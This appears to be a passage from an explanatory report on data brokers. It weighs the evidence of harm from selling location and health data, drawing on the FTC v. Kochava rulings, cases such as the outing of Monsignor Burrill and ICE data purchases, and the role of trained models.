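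In August 2026, a federal judge refused to pause dozens of lawsuits under the New Jersey law while the Third Circuit considered whether the law is constitutional, according to Law360's *Data Brokers Can't Pause Judicial Privacy Law Fight*. The Third Circuit's decision will not bind courts in Connecticut or California, which are in other circuits, but judges there may find its reasoning persuasive.

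If Spokeo wins because Connecticut's law covers public records, DROP could survive, since DROP exempts those records. A ruling that all brokered data is protected speech would threaten DROP much more. It could also threaten the deletion platform for brokers that, according to the law firm Hunton, Connecticut must build by July 1, 2028.

*Sorrell* did not address whether requiring a company to delete a trained model restricts speech. Unlike a people-search profile, a pregnancy model on a broker's own server communicates nothing until someone uses it, so it looks more like equipment than speech. But the Court also struck down the part of Vermont's law that restricted how drug makers used information internally, so a broker could argue that learning from lawfully acquired data deserves protection too.

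## What counts as harm and what has been documented

A state defending a deletion law against a free speech challenge has to show what harm the law prevents. The FTC had to do something similar when it tried to stop Kochava from selling location data. In debates about data brokers, people use "harm" to mean at least four things, and proving one may do little to prove another.

Loss of privacy can be a harm in itself. On this view, a broker wrongs a woman when it sells a record of her clinic visit, even if the buyer never looks at it. Many patients seem to agree. In a 2022 American Medical Association survey, more than 92% of patients thought their health data should not be for sale, according to Scaturro and Zenda.

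Selling location data can also raise the risk of later injury. Someone hiding from a violent partner is less safe once records of her phone's movements are for sale, even if he never finds them. Former regulators writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation point out that a week of coffee shop visits can reveal her routine to a stalker, even if he doesn't know that she went to a shelter.

Sometimes a buyer uses the data to injure someone, for example by blackmailing her, revealing private information about her to her employer or attacking her. Courts are used to dealing with such injuries, but the victim has to trace her injury to a dataset she has probably never heard of.

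A score can lead to unfair treatment even if nobody intended harm. For example, some drivers' insurance premiums allegedly rose because of GM's driving data. In August 2026, the FTC warned retailers about using private consumer data to raise prices, according to Scaturro and Zenda.

A broker that sells data on a million people's clinic visits has injured all of them if loss of privacy counts as harm, even if no buyer misuses the data. The Yale commentary attributes to Tim Muris, a former FTC chair, the narrower view that an invasion of privacy counts only if it leads to some separate harm, which would mean that a sale without misuse injured nobody.

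### The FTC's argument against Kochava

The FTC can ask a court to stop a business practice that is unfair. Since 1994, the FTC Act has set a three-part test for unfairness, which gives the agency's argument three premises:

1. Kochava's sales cause substantial injury to consumers, or are likely to.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

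To support the first premise, the FTC argued that the sales invade privacy, because Kochava sold profiles that included people's medical conditions, religious activity and whether their children might have special needs. It also argued that the sales put people at risk of stigma, discrimination, violence and emotional distress, because Kochava hardly checked who was buying. Someone could request the free sample of location data with a personal email address, "self" as the company and "business" as the intended use. Kochava approved such requests in as little as 24 hours.

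To support the second premise, the FTC argued that people cannot avoid a company they don't know exists. Its evidence included a consent screen that did not mention Kochava and made the same cash offer as the screen in the Gravy case.

The FTC argued that Kochava could protect people at reasonable cost by removing sensitive places from its data feed. In August 2022, Kochava announced Privacy Block, a feature that it said did so. The FTC alleged that the feature missed some sensitive places, but its existence suggests that such a safeguard was affordable.

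### What the court decided

Judge B. Lynn Winmill dismissed the FTC's first complaint on May 4, 2023, but allowed the agency to amend it. In his *Memorandum Decision and Order* for the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, he accepted that an invasion of privacy can be a substantial injury, and that a company can cause injury by creating a significant risk that others will do harm. But he found that the FTC had not alleged enough facts to support either theory.

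The FTC had written only that buyers "could" identify and harm people, not that they were likely to. Winmill thought three things made the privacy injury less severe. First, buyers had to infer private facts from coordinates, and not everyone who visits a cancer clinic is a patient. Second, anyone could lawfully learn similar facts by watching people in the street or looking up property records. Third, the FTC had not indicated how many people the sales affected.

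Tracking people through location data takes far less work per person than watching them in the street. A private investigator needs a week to follow one person for a week, whereas Kochava advertised data on 35 million phones a day.

The FTC filed an amended complaint in June 2023 that gave examples of people who had suffered harm and detailed Kochava's other products. Judge Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho refused to dismiss it on February 3, 2024. He wrote in his *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2024) that Kochava had allegedly sold detailed profiles of millions of people, not merely "bits and pieces" of data that were lawfully available elsewhere, and that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial.

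The FTC filed a third version of its complaint in July 2024 to add Kochava's subsidiary, and Kochava again asked the court to dismiss the case. Winmill denied the request on February 3, 2025 (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, *Memorandum Decision and Order*, 2025). The table lists the company's main objections across the three rulings.

| Kochava's objection | Winmill's answer |
|---|---|
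| A practice is unfair only if it also breaks some other law or established policy | The FTC Act contains no such requirement |
| Only tangible injuries count | The Act requires "substantial" injury, and the law has long protected privacy |
| The FTC's examples of harm did not involve Kochava's data | Harm from similar data supports the claim that Kochava's sales are likely to cause harm |
| Other people do the harm | A company can cause injury by creating a significant risk of it |
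| The data reveals private facts only by inference | Kochava allegedly makes the inferences itself, and some are fairly reliable, such as those from daily use of an app for managing cancer treatment |
| Consumers benefit from location data | The FTC wants safeguards for sensitive data, not an end to the whole business |

Other courts might disagree with Winmill on the first objection. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in 2018 that an unfair practice must violate an existing legal standard, while the Tenth Circuit had earlier ruled that it need not. Winmill followed the approach of courts in the Ninth Circuit, which includes Idaho.

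The objection about tangible injury has some support in the law's history. A 1993 Senate report on the three-part test said that emotional impact and "more subjective types of harm alone" should not make a practice unfair. Kochava argued that this sentence rules out intangible injuries, citing Douglas Meal's law review article *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act*, which criticises the first two rulings. Winmill replied that an injury can be intangible without being subjective. If a stranger reads a woman's medical history, she has lost something even if she never finds out or feels upset.

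The rulings establish that the FTC can sue over likely injury without waiting for a victim. Whether Kochava injured anyone remained undecided, because at that stage the judge had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true. Winmill decided only that the sales plausibly constitute substantial injury, so the Yale commentary goes too far in writing that the court "found" that they do. Kochava denied that customers could link its products in the way the FTC described, and the 2026 settlement ended the case without a trial on that question.

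Winmill also did not say how likely an injury has to be. If one in 100,000 of the 300 million people in Kochava's profile database suffered a serious injury because of a sale, there would be 3,000 victims, but each person's risk would be only 0.001%. A court might call the injury substantial based on the total, or unlikely based on each person's risk. The privacy theory avoids this problem because everyone whose profile Kochava sold counts as injured.

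### The priest and the dating app

The best-documented harm from app location data is the exposure of Monsignor Jeffrey Burrill, the top administrative official of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops. The conference announced his resignation on July 20, 2021, shortly before the Catholic news outlet The Pillar published its report on him. According to Religion News Service, The Pillar said it had used "commercially available" data from an unnamed vendor. The Pillar linked the data to Burrill's phone and reported that he had visited gay bars and private homes while using the dating app Grindr.

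According to Gizmodo, The Pillar wrote that one phone had sent Grindr signals almost daily, over parts of three years, from both Burrill's office and his official residence. The same phone had appeared at the conference's meetings in other cities. Few people other than Burrill would have been in all those places, so the dataset did not need to contain his name to identify him. The Pillar hired a consulting firm to authenticate the data.

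This is strong evidence that commercial data led to an injury, because The Pillar described the data and Burrill resigned just before its report. How The Pillar got the data is less certain. In his *Complaint for Damages* against Grindr, Burrill alleges that the foundation Catholic Laity and Clergy for Renewal bought his data and forwarded it to The Pillar. The foundation's president, Jayd Henricks, says it obtained Grindr data to help bishops support their priests, but denies giving information to The Pillar, according to *A priest sues Grindr after he was outed, his lawsuit says*.

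The public may never learn which account is right, because arbitration proceedings are usually private. A California judge indicated in April 2025 that he might send the case to arbitration (Clough, 2025, *Grindr Closer To Arbitrating Suit By 'Outed' Catholic Priest*), and *Catholic priest ordered to arbitrate claims against gay dating app* reports that the case went there.

### Home addresses and violence

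Several killings have involved personal details that the attacker found or bought online. The clearest link to a seller is in the killing of Amy Boyer in New Hampshire in 1999. Liam Youens paid Docusearch, an online information service, for her Social Security number and workplace address, then went to her workplace and killed her. In 2003, the New Hampshire Supreme Court ruled that a company selling such information must take reasonable care not to endanger the person whose information it sells, because stalking is a foreseeable result.

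The evidence that a data broker was involved is weaker in two better-known attacks on public officials. In July 2020, a lawyer went to the New Jersey home of Esther Salas, a federal judge, killed her son and wounded her husband. The state named Daniel's Law after her son. Salas has said that the lawyer had compiled a file on her from information online. But he could have found her address in free public records rather than through a broker, and her account does not show which he used.

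In June 2025, a gunman killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband, and wounded another legislator and his wife. According to an FBI affidavit, the suspect's notebooks contained a list of 11 people-search sites. The list is good evidence that he considered using these data brokers, but it doesn't prove that any of them supplied the victims' addresses, since politicians' addresses are often public.

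All three cases involved addresses or other identifying details, not phone location data, so the state bans on selling precise geolocation would probably not have stopped these attackers from looking up a home address.

### Cancer patients and unproven cures

Chris McQueen of San Diego finished treatment for leukaemia about a year and a half before Scaturro and Zenda's story appeared in October 2026. McQueen's phone showed ads during routine oncologist visits for juice cleanses, "natural" treatments and clinics in Mexico that promised recovery with little chemotherapy. McQueen worries that some patients will try such treatments instead of following medical advice, and that they could die as a result.

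McQueen and other patients blame data brokers, and they may be right, since brokers sell segments based on visits to medical sites. But the timing of an ad doesn't show how the advertiser chose its audience. An advertising platform could have picked McQueen because of earlier searches, videos or posts about leukaemia. A researcher could test this by carrying new phones with identical histories to different places, including cancer clinics, and comparing the ads each phone receives.

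McQueen's experience is therefore weak evidence of harm from brokered data, although it shows what such harm might look like. The account also covers only the ads and McQueen's distress, and does not report that any patient gave up effective treatment because of the ads.

### Abortion investigations

The FTC cited two cases of abortion-related advertising as evidence that people are targeted by location. In one, a broker showed ads about alternatives to abortion on phones detected in or near clinics. In the other, an anti-abortion group aimed ads at clinic visitors, and some of the ads led to websites promoting a scientifically unsupported "abortion reversal" procedure. People viewed that group's ads 14.3 million times, but this figure does not show how many women acted on them.

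Two well-known abortion investigations relied on records other than purchased location data. In one, a Nebraska case that began in 2022, police used a search warrant to obtain Facebook messages between a mother and her daughter. Many people fear that prosecutors will also buy location data to find women who have had abortions.

The Texas case is closer to the trade in personal data. In May 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that a sheriff's officer had searched Flock Safety's nationwide network of licence plate cameras for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation later obtained show that deputies had opened a death investigation and had asked prosecutors whether they could charge her. The search shows that police will use a commercial tracking system in an abortion case, but the woman was not prosecuted,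 and the tracking data came from cameras, not phones.

A prosecution that began with bought phone data could be hard to recognise, because police might use the data to identify a suspect, then get a warrant for her phone and rely in court only on the evidence found on it.

### Breaches

A broker's customers may promise not to misuse its data, but those promises offer no protection if the data is stolen. In January 2025, hackers posted a sample of data from the location broker Gravy Analytics. Its parent company, Unacast, told Norway's data protection authority that someone had used a stolen key to enter its cloud storage. Baptiste Robert, a security researcher, found more than 30 million location points in the sample, including some at the White House and at military bases.

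The breach is firm evidence of lost privacy and raised risk. It does not by itself show that anyone used the data to hurt a particular person, and evidence of that might take years to emerge. The victims also have few ways to protect themselves, because they can't replace a record of where they slept last year as they would a stolen credit card, and moving to a new address is expensive.

### Police and immigration purchases

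In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a phone's past locations from its carrier. Agencies that buy similar data from a broker usually don't seek a warrant. Critics call this the "data broker loophole". Lawmakers from both parties have argued for closing it, but Congress has not done so.

Maryland's limits on data sales do cover such purchases, except when police have a warrant or subpoena, or when immigration agencies have a warrant or a legal right to the data.

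On behalf of the immigrant rights group We Are CASA and 11 other organisations, Georgetown University's Technology Law Clinic asked Maryland's attorney general in August 2026 to investigate several companies. According to Joffe-Block, the complaint alleges that Penlink sells phone location data through a product called Webloc, and that Flock Safety, Motorola, Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis and Insight LPR sell the locations of cars recorded by licence plate readers. Another company, ThunderCat Technology, has a contract to give a branch of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) data on taxpayer identification numbers, which many immigrants without Social Security numbers use.

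Penlink called the allegations false and said it does not process or sell Marylanders' precise location data. It asked the groups to withdraw their complaint against it. It did not answer questions about a Webloc contract with the Baltimore County police, but said that another product, PLX, only helps police organise location data they already have. Thomson Reuters said that it complies with the law and that its licence plate product cannot follow a car in real time. The attorney general's office declined to comment.

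The contracts are good evidence that agencies buy this kind of data or the tools to search it. The allegation that the companies broke Maryland law has not been proven. Joffe-Block's report doesn't describe anyone whom ICE found or arrested because of a purchase. Such people might not know, since agents don't have to explain how the agency found their address.

George Escobar, the director of We Are CASA, described another kind of harm. He said parents worry about updating their address with state agencies, and that some people have grown wary of any institution that collects personal data, even when they qualify for its programmes. If so, the data trade may lead families to miss out on public benefits even when no agency buys their records. His statement reflects what his organisation's staff have seen and does not measure how many people have avoided these institutions.

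### What trained models add

Exposing Burrill, finding Boyer's workplace and breaking into Gravy's storage did not require a trained model. A list of locations or addresses was enough. Models matter more when someone wants to search millions of records or guess facts that no record contains.

AI models could make it much cheaper to identify people from location data. Catholic Laity and Clergy for Renewal spent at least $4 million on its project, according to a recording of its president. If software could match phones to homes and workplaces automatically, a group with far less money could do the same. In March 2026, 17 state attorneys general told Congress that AI can quickly identify people in records that don't include names and build intimate profiles of them. They cited federal purchases of mobile location data and billions of airline ticket records, according to the Maryland Attorney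 General's *Attorney General Brown Calls on Congress to Close Loophole* (2026). They also asked Congress to require the deletion of algorithms trained on unlawfully collected data.

Their warning is plausible, because knowing a few places a person has been is usually enough to single out their location trail. But the announcement includes no test of how many people an agency's AI has identified or how often it was wrong.

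In January 2026, 404 Media reported that ICE was using ELITE, a tool made by the software company Palantir that shows possible deportation targets on a map and gives a "confidence score" for each person's current address. A wrong address could send armed agents to someone else's home. The report doesn't establish how accurate the scores are or how much of the underlying data came from brokers.

A model can also affect people who have disclosed nothing about a trait, since it can score them using patterns learned from other people.

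Mistakes are harder to notice when they come from a model. Kochava's "Expecting Parents" segment held more than 11 million advertising IDs. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year, and pregnancy lasts about nine months, so roughly 2.7 million women are pregnant at any one time, or 5.4 million expectant parents if each pregnancy has two. Some of them will have several devices, but many of the labels were probably wrong or out of date. A segment built from handwritten rules could contain the same mistakes.

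The law generally gives people more help with errors in credit reports than with errors in marketing scores. If a credit bureau's report leads an insurer to charge a woman more, federal law entitles her to a notice and lets her dispute the report. An advertiser that shows her worse offers because of a marketing score usually doesn't have to notify her. She may not know there is a score to dispute, and she may never see the offers that other people received.

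The clearest case of a model helping to cause financial injury involves Epsilon, the marketing broker that declared reproductive health data to California. In 2021, it agreed to pay $150 million to settle a federal criminal charge. It admitted that employees had sold data on more than 30 million consumers to clients running fraudulent mail schemes, many of them aimed at older people. Epsilon's business was to use data modelling to identify the people most likely to respond to a client's mailings, who in a fraudulent scheme are the most likely victims. The fraud would have been possible with an ordinary mailing list, but a better-targeted list yields more victims per letter.

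| Harm | What causes it | Does it need a trained model? |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers can see where a person goes | Collection and sale | No |
| A thief steals location trails | Collection and storage | No |
| A buyer exposes or attacks someone | Sale | No |
| Police follow someone without a warrant | Sale | No, but a model can search many more people |
| Swindlers find likely victims | Sale | No, but a model can improve the list |
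| A company guesses a trait that a person told nobody | Use of her data, often with other people's | Usually, though a handwritten rule can make crude guesses |
| An insurer charges more because of a score | Sale and use | No, a handwritten formula can produce the score |
| A model reproduces a person's private record | Training | Yes |

The evidence is weakest for harms that could only happen if a model were trained on the data. Researchers have extracted personal details from language models, but those details came mostly from text on the public web, not from location trails or health records bought from a broker.

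### The benefits of brokerage

Advertising groups say targeted ads pay for free apps, save consumers time and make products easier to find. Jim Potter, who runs an advertising trade group for health marketing, told Scaturro and Zenda that a privacy law should not prevent businesses from providing "the services consumers request and expect." Hardly anyone requests a service from a data broker, so his argument applies better to apps and shops than to a broker like Kochava.

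There is evidence that personal data makes some advertising cheaper. Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues, including a Meta researcher, experimented with ads on Meta's platforms and estimated that the typical cost of winning a new customer would rise by about a third without data on what people did on other companies' sites and apps. But the advertisers supplied that data. Brokers' audience segments have often performed poorly in tests, so an advertiser might lose less by giving them up.

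The benefit to public health research is better supported. Serina Chang and colleagues (2021) used phone data from the broker SafeGraph to model how COVID-19 spread among 98 million people in ten American metropolitan areas. They found that a small share of places, such as crowded restaurants, accounted for most of the predicted infections. Limiting how many people could enter each place would therefore work better than reducing everyone's movements equally.

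The researchers used counts of people travelling between neighbourhoods and places, not records of each person's movements. Such counts can mislead if they leave out some groups. Amanda Coston and colleagues (2021) compared SafeGraph's data with voting records in North Carolina and found that it was less likely to capture older and non-white voters. The $160 file on Planned Parenthood visits also came from SafeGraph, which stopped selling data on family planning centres after a journalist bought the file. The company could withhold that data and still supply researchers with data on restaurants.

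Banks use brokered data to detect fraud. If someone applies for a loan under a name that has never appeared with the stated address or phone number, the bank can ask for more proof of identity. This could save the bank and the victim of identity theft a lot of money. The size of this benefit is hard for outsiders to measure, partly because a bank that explained exactly how it catches thieves would help them avoid detection.

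The data trade can undermine its own benefits, such as identity checks. Many organisations used to verify people's identities by asking questions based on their credit files, such as which street they had once lived on. In 2017, hackers stole records on about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax. In 2019, the US Government Accountability Office urged federal agencies to stop relying on such questions because thieves could use stolen data to answer them.
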